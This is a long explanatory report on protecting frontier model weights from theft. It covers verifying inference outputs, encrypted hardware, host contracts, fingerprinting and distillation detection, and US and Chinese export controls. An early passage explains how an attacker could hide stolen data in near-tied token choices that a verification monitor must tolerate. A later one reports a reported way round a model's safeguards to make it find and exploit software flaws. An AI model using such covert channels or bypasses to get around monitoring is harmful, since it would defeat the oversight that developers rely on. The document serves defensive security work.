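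The developer's gateway logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate verification server rechecks a random sample with a trusted copy of the model. The server runs each of these answers through the model in a single pass and calculates which token the model would have picked at every position, so it doesn't have to generate the answers again.

Even an honest host's hardware won't reproduce every token, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Accelerators may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model produces. The researchers sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, and it produced more than one next token at about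 5% of the points in the answers. With a Llama model on their own equipment, this happened at only 0.2% of the points.

The verifier has to tolerate such differences, so an attacker can hide a little data in them. A choice between two acceptable tokens can carry 1 bit, while a free choice from a typical vocabulary can carry about 16. In the researchers' main experiments, roughly 2% of positions had two acceptable tokens, which would allow an average of 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1% of a free choice. Attackers might hide more by finding prompts that produce more near-ties.

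The researchers tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, on 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they cut the hidden channel to less than 0.5% of its original capacity. At that rate, they calculate, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 1% in the egress example is slightly more cautious than this result, but the result may not carry over to a frontier service. The tests also did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by letting a smaller one draft its tokens, and some versions of it could give an attacker more capacity.

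The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. A provider that rechecks 100 million tokens a day would get 1 million false flags at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. At either rate, the provider would have to combine flags by customer, machine or period before anyone investigated, and the researchers leave the method to the provider.

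They don't measure the total cost of checking, but it should be modest. Reading an answer typically uses the hardware 3 to 5 times as efficiently as writing it, and the provider needs to check only a sample. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, 460 random messages are enough for a 99% chance of including at least one. Confirming an attack takes more messages, because the check also flags some honest answers. For example, rechecking 5% of traffic at a quarter of the cost of generating it would add 1.25% to the computing bill. The provider would also have to build and protect the verification server.

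The method relies on complete logs, an honest verification server, and seeds and samples that the attacker can't choose or predict. It doesn't help against someone who physically removes a drive or sends signals through the timing of answers. If a host withholds prompts and outputs from the developer, as Amazon's cloud business promises to do, the checks would have to run at the host's site, probably under encrypted execution so that the host couldn't tamper with them.

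### What is ready to use

According to Gekker and colleagues, developers can already buy hardware for encrypted execution, and Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring it into everyday use. Egress limits, divided keys and supervised installation need no scientific breakthrough. Memory scrambling and inference verification have working code, but their published tests used fairly small models.

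In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues still list important parts of encrypted execution as unfinished. Attestation has no common standard, so a developer that uses an AMD processor with an NVIDIA accelerator has to combine two different kinds of proof. The agenda also includes finding better ways to manage keys across many machines, monitor a model without looking inside its protected area, and extend the protection to training.

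The tamper-resistant weight module is much further from being ready. It would be a sealed device that stores the weights, does all the computing, and returns answers to requests. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could use to copy the weights. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance good enough to stop states will take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production. Somebody also has to decide who holds the module's keys. In today's trusted execution environments, the hardware vendor usually holds them, which a government in another country may not accept.

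### Contract terms for hosts and testers

A contract should state where the host may run the model and what security level it must meet, and RAND's levels are a convenient measure. It should require the host to log every administrator session, read of the weights file, restored backup and large outgoing transfer. The host should send these logs to the developer as it creates them, so that a dishonest administrator can't change them later without being detected. Both sides should keep the logs for several years, because some intrusions go undiscovered for that long.

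The developer also needs the right to audit the host's systems, not just its policies. Gekker and colleagues recommend separating auditing from consulting and changing the assessors regularly. They also say that concerns about proprietary information should not block inspection. A host with other customers to protect could admit vetted assessors who report only what the developer needs to know. Several contributors to the agenda work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, as the agenda discloses. The advice still seems sound, but a developer should check whether an audit finds real weaknesses before paying for more.

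The host or contractor should have to notify the developer as soon as it reasonably suspects an incident, because confirmation can take weeks. Notice within 24 hours would come too late to stop a copy that takes 13 minutes, but it would let the developer withdraw keys, preserve evidence and check other sites for the same weakness. The contract should name people on both sides who can shut down a machine immediately, without first having to discuss the lost revenue.

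When the work ends, the host should delete every copy, including backups, and confirm this in writing. If all the copies are encrypted, destroying the keys makes any surviving backups unreadable too. Written confirmation can't prove that nobody made another copy, which is one reason to mark each recipient's copy differently.

The host should need the developer's permission before it passes any work to a subcontractor, and the subcontractor should accept the same terms. Otherwise a developer may negotiate strict conditions with a large cloud company and still find its weights on the machines of a small firm it has never heard of. The permission requirement should cover maintenance companies and software suppliers that can access the weights, even if they never run the model.

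Outside testers need similar terms, with a shorter period of access and a deletion date. But requiring round-the-clock security staff or unlimited damages would leave testing to a few large companies, so letting testers work on the developer's own machines is usually better. The confidentiality terms should cover the weights and methods without letting the developer suppress an unwelcome safety finding.

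## Tracing a leaked or copied model to its source

A developer who finds a suspicious model may want to know whether it derives from their own weights, which recipient's copy leaked, or whether someone trained it on their model's outputs. These questions need separate answers. Miqu's weights, for example, derive from Meta's Llama 2, but the leak came from a customer of Mistral. Comparing weights or answers can reveal a derived model. Identifying the recipient is much harder unless the developer gave each one a differently marked copy. A distilled model has its own weights, so the evidence has to come from the text it generates.

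### Comparing two sets of weights

Training starts from random weights. Two models that start from different ones end up with their weights arranged differently, even if they train on the same data, but a fine-tuned copy keeps much of the original's arrangement.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. The units in a layer have no natural order, so unrelated models would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. The tester measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles one model's units and measures again, many times. If the original pair is more similar than all of 999 shuffled versions, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the models are unrelated) is 1 in 1,000.

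The researchers applied a faster version to 21 public models with the Llama 2 architecture, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had started from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to more than a third of Llama 2's original training. They also confirmed that Miqu derives from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had said.

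Someone can defeat this first test by disguising the weights, so the researchers designed a second one that matches up the models' units before comparing them. It also works on models with different architectures. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its p-values were spread roughly as chance would predict, so a 1% threshold should wrongly flag about 1% of such pairs. The p-values for related pairs were close to zero, even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch.

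*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) starts by comparing the tables of numbers that represent the tokens in two models' vocabularies. It finds the rotation or reordering that best aligns the two tables, then calculates how likely unrelated models are to align that well. On LeaFBench, a public benchmark, the method found every related pair at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, while four earlier methods found between 37% and 99%.

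Adding random noise is a poor way to hide a copy from this method. Noise as large as the table's typical values cut one small model's score on a knowledge test from 50% to 27%, close to guessing, but left the alignment above 99% of its maximum. Replacing the vocabulary hid the copy only at first, with no significant match after 1.6 billion tokens of retraining but an overwhelming one by 3.3 billion.

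Neither method shows which model came first, and two models with a common ancestor also match. An accuser therefore needs release dates or access records to show who copied whom.

### Secret probes and the odds of a false match

If a suspect model is only available through an API, the developer can test it with secret probes, which are prompts that the developer's model answers in a way other models rarely do. Zhang and Goldstein describe a dispute over the models Llama3-V and MiniCPM in which the probes were rare ancient Chinese inscriptions and the expected answers were their modern characters.

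Developers can also train such answers into a model on purpose. *iSeal* (2025) ties them to a secret key, so that a thief can't find and remove them and nobody else can claim the model by guessing. *CTCC* (2025) tested planted answers after model merging (blending the weights of several models), after pruning (removing some weights), and after fine-tuning on up to 52,000 examples.

Suppose unrelated models match any one probe 1% of the time, and a suspect model matches 8 of 20 independent probes. Under the null hypothesis that the suspect is unrelated, the chance of exactly 8 matches is 125,970 × 0.01⁸ × 0.99¹², where 125,970 is the number of ways to choose 8 probes from 20. Adding the much smaller chances of 9 to 20 matches gives about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 90 billion. If the developer tested 2 million public models, it would expect about 0.00002 false matches. The 12 failed probes don't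 show that the suspect is unrelated, because fine-tuning may have erased those answers.

The calculation is only as good as its assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that an unrelated model matches 8 or more | Expected false matches in 2 million models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent probes, each matched 1% of the time | 1 in 90 billion | 0.00002 |
| 5 groups of 4 probes that match or fail together, each group matched 1% of the time | About 1 in 1,000 | About 2,000 |
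| 20 independent probes, each matched 10% of the time | About 1 in 2,400 | About 830 |

Probes are dependent if, for example, eight of them consist of two questions, each worded four ways. Eight matches then amount to only two coincidences. If the 2 million models include one real copy, about 2,000 innocent models would match as well.

The base rate, here the 1%, can be wrong because the developer measured it on the wrong models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) warns against judging a specialised coding model by how often general models match, since two independent coding models will agree more often. Measuring a low rate also takes many trials. Even if 15 unrelated models each fail all 20 probes, giving 300 failures, the true rate could still be about 1%.

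Nikolić and colleagues' test gives random prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent and counts how often both choose the same next token, so it needs no secret answers. The test classifies the suspect as derived only if the suspect's choices match the parent's significantly more often than they match those of any control model. On benchmarks with more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived ones, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct.

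That still means 5 to 10 of every 100 accusations are wrong. In the larger benchmark, 383 of the 531 models were derived, so a search in which copies are rare would produce a much higher share of wrong accusations. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and the researchers didn't test people who were trying to avoid detection.

A wrong baseline caused a public dispute in January 2026. The chief executive of the South Korean company Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from Upstage, also South Korean, was derived from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a 96.8% similarity in certain parts of the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale values inside the network. Digital Today reports that the next day Upstage's chief executive showed about 70 industry and government officials the model's training logs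 and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

Sionic AI acknowledged in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* that a cosine similarity as high as 0.99 between two models' LayerNorm weights means little without a comparison with other pairs of models. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close together, which inflates cosine similarity. For example, the lists (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Subtracting the average of 0.5 from each number first lowers it to −0.5, because where one list is above average, the other tends to be below.

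### Marking each recipient's copy

An ordinary fingerprint is the same in every copy, so it can't show who leaked the model. A developer that gives weights to 20 recipients could train 40 secret answers into each copy, with two possible versions of each answer and a different random combination for every recipient. If a leaked copy still gives 36 of the 40 answers assigned to one recipient, the chance that it would match another given recipient's combination at least that well is about 1 in 11 million. The chance that it would match at least one of the other 19 that well is about 1 in 570,000.

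This example is illustrative, and published tests mostly address who owns a model, not which recipient leaked it. The closest is *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), which spreads an owner's identity across the meaning of many answers so that the owner can recover it even if some of them change. The paper reports that the mark survived fine-tuning, pruning, merging and quantization (compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely). The same approach could presumably encode a recipient's name, but that needs its own test, especially if two recipients might merge their copies and mix the marks.

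The developer must also mark the copies it keeps. Otherwise a copy leaked by its own staff would carry no recipient's mark, or would carry a customer's mark if the staff had access to that customer's copy. A developer that knows every mark could also frame a customer, so it would be fairer for an outside party to keep the list of marks and record each delivery. Even a correct match identifies only the copy and not who leaked it, because an intruder may have stolen it from a customer that followed all the rules.

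### Detecting a distilled model

Weight tests cannot detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a student model as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random weights.

Alternatively, the provider can watermark the teacher model's answers. It uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two and slightly favours words from one half. If 560 of 1,000 words come from the favoured half, when 500 would be expected, the chance of a count at least that high arising by coincidence is about 1 in 12,000, assuming that the word choices are independent. A student model trained on enough of these answers may learn the same preference. But rewriting the answers can remove the watermark, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later training often weakens or removes it.

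Their own method doesn't need a watermark. It compares the suspect with an earlier version of the same model and measures how far its loss has fallen on each possible teacher's answers, where a lower loss means better prediction. If the loss falls from 1.4 to 1.0 on teacher A's answers and from 1.0 to 0.9 on teacher B's, the larger improvement points to A. The suspect still predicts B's answers better, but only because the earlier version already did.

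The researchers trained 24 small student models and kept the 19 that distillation had improved. For each one, the method picked the right teacher from four candidates. It also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven publicly released students of DeepSeek's R1. In a separate experiment with one small student, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

Deciding whether distillation happened at all is harder, because the real teacher may not be among the candidates. The researchers set a detection threshold using some of the models and tested it on others. To count false detections, they removed the real teacher from the candidates, so any detection was false.

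| Real teacher | Students detected | False detections when the threshold was set with this teacher's other students | False detections when the teacher was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The test also detected six of the seven R1 students and produced no false accusations when the researchers removed R1 from the list. So the method looks good for a known teacher, but it would be reckless to accuse a company because its model crossed a threshold set using other teachers. These results cover the simplest case, in which a student learns from one teacher in the last stage of training.

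The method failed completely on the R1 students when the tester had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning. So an outsider can't rely on it for a teacher whose full reasoning is hidden, such as Claude or Gemini. Anthropic and Google have their own models' full reasoning and could run a better test, though the experiment doesn't show whether it would work on a student trained only on summaries. The tester also needs a suitable earlier version of the suspect and the probabilities the suspect assigns to each token, which many services don't reveal.

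Rawat and colleagues applied the method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B and found that R1 was the best match. The timing fits, because DeepSeek released R1 between the preview and final versions of QwQ. The researchers call the result preliminary and warn that current models often build on one another in complicated ways. One author works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the subject, but the code is public, so others can repeat the tests.

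Other researchers are trying to get more reliable error rates. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train two sets of comparison models, one distilled from the teacher and one not, and see which set the suspect resembles. They detected every distilled suspect at a 2% significance level, but only with one teacher and small models. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tackles the narrower problem of identifying which questions a student trained on. That could be more useful in a legal dispute, because a provider could compare those questions with the ones a suspicious account sent.

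### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Four days later an account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's public Qwen-2.5 14B. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), lists six authors, but zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, described an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

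The paper measures how widely the weights vary in four parts of each layer's attention mechanism, and compares models by how this spread changes from the first layer to the last. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen averaged 0.927, while most pairs among 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. It also found similar patterns outside the attention mechanism, and showed that a Qwen model kept its pattern after Alibaba converted it into a mixture of experts. Huawei's published code contained a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team.

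Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also said it had followed the relevant rules when using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That would explain the copyright notice, which is evidence of shared code but not of shared weights. The accusing analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found that an archived copy was still available.

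The correlation is harder to dismiss. In Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, the HonestAGI method found 99% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. But at that rate, comparing a new model with 100 unrelated ones should produce about one false match. Each curve also contains far less information than the model's billions of weights, since it has only one point per layer and neighbouring layers may be alike.

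The baseline is a bigger problem because correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The paper describes this range as natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. Unless the pairs near 0.9 also share weights, a correlation nearly as high as Pangu's can arise without copying. Twelve models are too few to show how often this happens between companies.

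The evidence justified asking Huawei for an explanation, but it didn't prove that Huawei had started from Qwen's weights. It was even weaker support for the paper's suggestion that someone there had knowingly fabricated a technical report. Zhang and Goldstein later compared 25 models, including Pangu, and still listed Pangu's origin as unclear. Early checkpoints and training logs, which Upstage showed in its own dispute, would be much better evidence than either side's statements. Qwen-2.5 14B was already public, so even a proven copy would have meant missing credit and a false claim of originality, not theft of a secret model.

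### What an attribution can support

A takedown request requires the least evidence. If a weight comparison gives a tiny p-value and the developer can show that its model came first, a repository has good reason to remove the file while it hears the uploader's side. The repository doesn't need to know who leaked the model. As with LLaMA, however, removing the file won't delete copies people have already downloaded.

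To make a contract claim, a developer must link the leaked or copied model to the party that signed the contract. A mark identifying the recipient helps, but the developer also has to show that the recipient broke a duty, such as a duty to keep the file encrypted. For distillation, the provider needs account records as well as a resemblance between student and teacher, because the student's developer may have trained on answers that other people had published, without ever opening an account. The account records may be the stronger evidence.

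Prosecutors have to prove what a particular person did and knew. A fingerprint could show that a company has a stolen model, but not which employee obtained it or whether managers knew where it came from. A government can impose sanctions without proving a crime in court, so a weak attribution could do a lot of damage before anyone tests it properly. Before imposing sanctions, officials should at least have an independent laboratory repeat the fingerprint comparison and let the accused company respond.

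The developer can make its evidence more credible by depositing the probes, the expected answers and the pass mark with an outside party before it tests the suspect model. Nobody can then accuse it of picking only the probes that happened to match. It should keep some probes in reserve, because a probe is no longer secret once the developer has explained it in court.

All these tests need either the suspect model's weights or its answers. A public service provides answers, but *From Construction to Injection* (2025) points out that the operator can filter suspicious queries and modify the model in ways that weaken the fingerprint. A state agency that runs a stolen model on an isolated network provides neither, and a company that uses one only for internal research can keep both private. The developer may never learn that the copy exists unless an employee reports it, investigators seize the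 machines or the weights leak again.

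## Export controls and legal duties on intermediaries

Export controls cover more people than contracts, which bind only those who sign them, and they apply before a model leaks, while fingerprints help only afterwards. Anyone who wants to send certain goods or information abroad must first get a government licence, and this requirement can follow the item from one owner to the next. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of these controls under the Export Administration Regulations.

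### How export law reaches a file

The code covers goods, software and technology. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use something, which can include a document on how to build a chip or train a model. BIS gives sensitive items a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the end user (who will use the item) and the end use (what they will do with it). Even an item without such a number usually needs a licence if it is going to a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy.

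If a developer in California sends a controlled file to a customer in Singapore, that is an export. If the customer sends the file on to a company in China, that is a re-export, and if it gives the file to another company in Singapore, that is an in-country transfer. Re-exports and in-country transfers can require a US licence even when neither party is American. The US government may struggle to punish a foreign intermediary that ignores this requirement, unless the intermediary has American suppliers, customers or assets to lose.

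If a developer shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its California office, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to the country where the engineer most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. US permanent residents don't count as foreign. The rule applies to conversations as well as files, which makes it one of the few legal controls on know-how that people carry in their heads. But it covers only technology that would need a licence for export to the engineer's country, and most expertise in training models wouldn't need one.

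The code does not cover published technology. If a developer puts its weights or a research paper on the internet for anyone to download and pass on, nobody needs a licence to send them abroad. This exclusion protects open research, and requiring a licence for a file that anyone can already download would achieve little. It also lets a developer escape a control on its weights by publishing them.

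Storing end-to-end encrypted data abroad generally doesn't count as an export, as long as the data stays out of Russia and countries under a US arms embargo. Giving someone the key can count as an export, so a developer that keeps the keys to its weights has a legal advantage as well as a technical one.

### The first US control on weights

BIS first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of certain advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations in total.

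In a list of red flags, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned companies that rent out computing to be careful if they were helping to train a model with controlled weights for a company that was headquartered in certain countries or whose ultimate parent was. A host in that position could end up exporting a frontier model.

The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The entry for weights stayed in the code, unenforced, for another 18 months.

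### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further than the Diffusion Rule by sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

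Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. An API account usually belongs to a company, and the provider has no reason to know each user's nationality. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but it exempted no one for Fable 5. Anthropic said these partners operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

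Such a document is called an "is-informed" letter because BIS uses it to inform one company that particular exports need a licence. These letters are private and often come before a public rule. According to Just Security, the department has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers, so a letter about every foreigner in the world was new.

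The department gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Diversion means an item reaches a user, or is put to a use, that the exporter did not intend.

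According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards that could be used to make the models find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. A foreign intelligence service could presumably do the same by opening an account or buying access from a reseller. Mayer Brown accepts that this concern had a factual basis. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models had them too. If so, restricting one company's models would have done little to reduce the risk.

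The resale market makes the letter look even less well designed. A nationality check would have blocked an honest Canadian programmer but missed a foreign service that bought access through an American's account. The worldwide shutdown did stop both, but it also cut off every American customer.

The letter also faced serious legal objections. BIS had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology is controlled only if it is required for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter didn't identify one. The letter also treated sending requests to a model as an export of the model. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither technology nor source code. Requiring a licence for Canada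 was also hard to justify by a risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian intelligence.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal ended the restriction without settling whether it had. The department could send another letter, and developers and customers don't know whether a court would uphold it. Mayer Brown's suggestion to publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer would be better, because it would be fairer to Anthropic's customers and give other developers time to prepare.

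### The rule on remote computing

Since October 2023, BIS has required a licence to ship advanced chips to any country if the chips are "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many exporters understood this to cover chips a Chinese company would own, but not chips it would rent. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and datacentres there rented computing to Chinese customers.

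BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a datacentre that will provide a significant volume of computing to or for certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the datacentre is and whoever owns it. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

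A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, the same figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch.

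At an assumed 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The threshold affects different kinds of work very differently:

| Task | Computing needed | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A training run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | More than 10 years on 750 chips |
| A run as large as those behind the biggest Chinese models | About 2 × 10²⁵ operations | About 2 years on 750 chips |
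| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight student on 6.4 billion tokens | About 1.2 × 10²¹ operations | A little over an hour on 750 chips |
| Running the trillion-weight model from the earlier example | 16 chips | About 2% of the threshold |
| Retraining all of that model's weights | At least 200 chips | About 27% of the threshold |

Real training is less tidy, but the differences are large enough that this hardly matters. The rule can seriously slow a company that trains large models from scratch. It does much less to stop a company that distils another model's answers or only wants to run stolen weights.

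The older rule partly fills this gap. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says that "for an entity" always included shipments to a datacentre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing. The older rule doesn't have the 12-million threshold. A small datacentre with 200 chips could therefore need a licence if it rented 150 of them to a Chinese company, while a very large one could rent out the same number without reaching either limit.

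### Who has to check

The new rule puts the main duty on chip suppliers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that, under the law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. It must find out what checks the datacentre makes on its customers, and whether any of those customers have Chinese owners. If the datacentre can't or won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships anything, or BIS will presume that it knew.

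These know-your-customer duties extend to the customer's customers. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also applies them to computing rented to a non-Chinese company that trains or helps to train models for a Chinese one, or supplies it with models. An honest datacentre operator may find this very hard to check. It can ask a Singaporean start-up who its owners are, but the start-up may reasonably refuse to hand over its client list.

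Datacentres can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power of sites that share resources over a network. Two linked sites that each give a Chinese customer 500 H100s together provide nearly 16 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold even though neither site does alone.

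If a datacentre starts providing that much computing to Chinese companies after delivery, the owner, operator or other party responsible for the change must also get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a supplier shipping chips without a licence has to warn the recipient of this duty. The duty applies even to a datacentre that bought its chips from another foreign company and has never dealt with an American one.

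Datacentres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. In guidance on 1 December, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and confirmed that it would decide applications case by case, according to the US broadcaster VOA. Operators that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every few years, but a weaker one to a company that plans to sell its equipment and close.

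The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these countries if the exporter files reports.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS may have the same legal problem here as the department had with the Anthropic letter. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

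The remote-computing rule nevertheless has a firmer basis than the letter did. It places a condition on the use of chips that crossed a border, as end-use controls have always done. The Anthropic letter involved no exported object, since the models stayed on machines that Anthropic controlled.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a weaker case for its claim about the past, that its 2023 rule already covered renting to Chinese companies. It now advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call several of BIS's claims contestable. In its May guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies, but also told genuine datacentre operators that the guidance didn't require them to stop using chips they already had. An operator that relied on BIS's earlier advice has a good argument for leniency.

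The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) commitment to the rule is also uncertain. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided. The rule's effect will depend heavily on how strictly BIS reviews the first applications.

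In November 2026, the same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, the only listed US control on model weights. The United States tightened its control of the computing that a recipient needs at the same time. Exporters may still need a licence for weights, but only because of who will receive them or how the recipient will use them.

### Subsidiaries and front companies

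The Entity List names specific companies, so a listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that isn't on it. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by companies on the Entity List or on a similar list of military end users (Cleary Trade Watch, 2025).

The rule was in force for about six weeks. After trade talks with China, the White House announced that it would suspend the rule for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), but shortly before then BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, without giving a reason, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule will return on that date unless BIS suspends it again, so a company signing a long contract now should find out who owns the other party.

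The headquarters test in the chip rules is still in force. It covers a subsidiary in Singapore if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, whether or not the parent is on any list. But the test applies only to advanced chips and related items, whereas the Entity List usually covers everything subject to the export regulations.

Neither test is much use against a well-made front company. Suppose a listed company provides all the money for a new firm but registers the shares in the name of a Singaporean lawyer. On paper, the listed company owns 0% of the firm, and the firm has no foreign parent. The law still forbids a supplier to ship chips if it knows who the real buyer is, but the ownership register won't show who that is. To find out, the supplier would have to ask where the money came from and who gives the instructions. For some chip exports, a January 2026 rule already makes suppliers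 look beyond the buyer. Applicants must list remote users in China and seven other places, along with users whose ultimate parent is headquartered there (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

Ownership checks also burden honest companies. A start-up with dozens of investors may not know who owns each fund, and a cautious supplier may refuse any company that has a shareholder with a Chinese name. BIS could reduce this burden by specifying which documents are sufficient proof of ownership.

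### China's draft controls

China is moving towards an export control on model weights just as the United States has removed its own. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. ChinaTalk (2026) counts 14 that would be banned outright and 26 that would require a licence. The ministries allowed a month for comments, but exporters had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, including any already under way.

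The draft covers large models that meet any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on a public ranking. The training threshold is the same as in the Diffusion Rule, and no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October, though four had passed the weight threshold. The ranking test is so vague that it could include almost any successful model, because the rankings can measure overall ability, safety, training efficiency or even how many requests a model receives.

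For a covered model, a company would need a licence to export the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture design or methods for efficient training. This covers know-how much more directly than the American entry for weights did. The registration duty also applies when a foreign company takes control of the technology, so a start-up could not avoid it by moving to Singapore before being sold.

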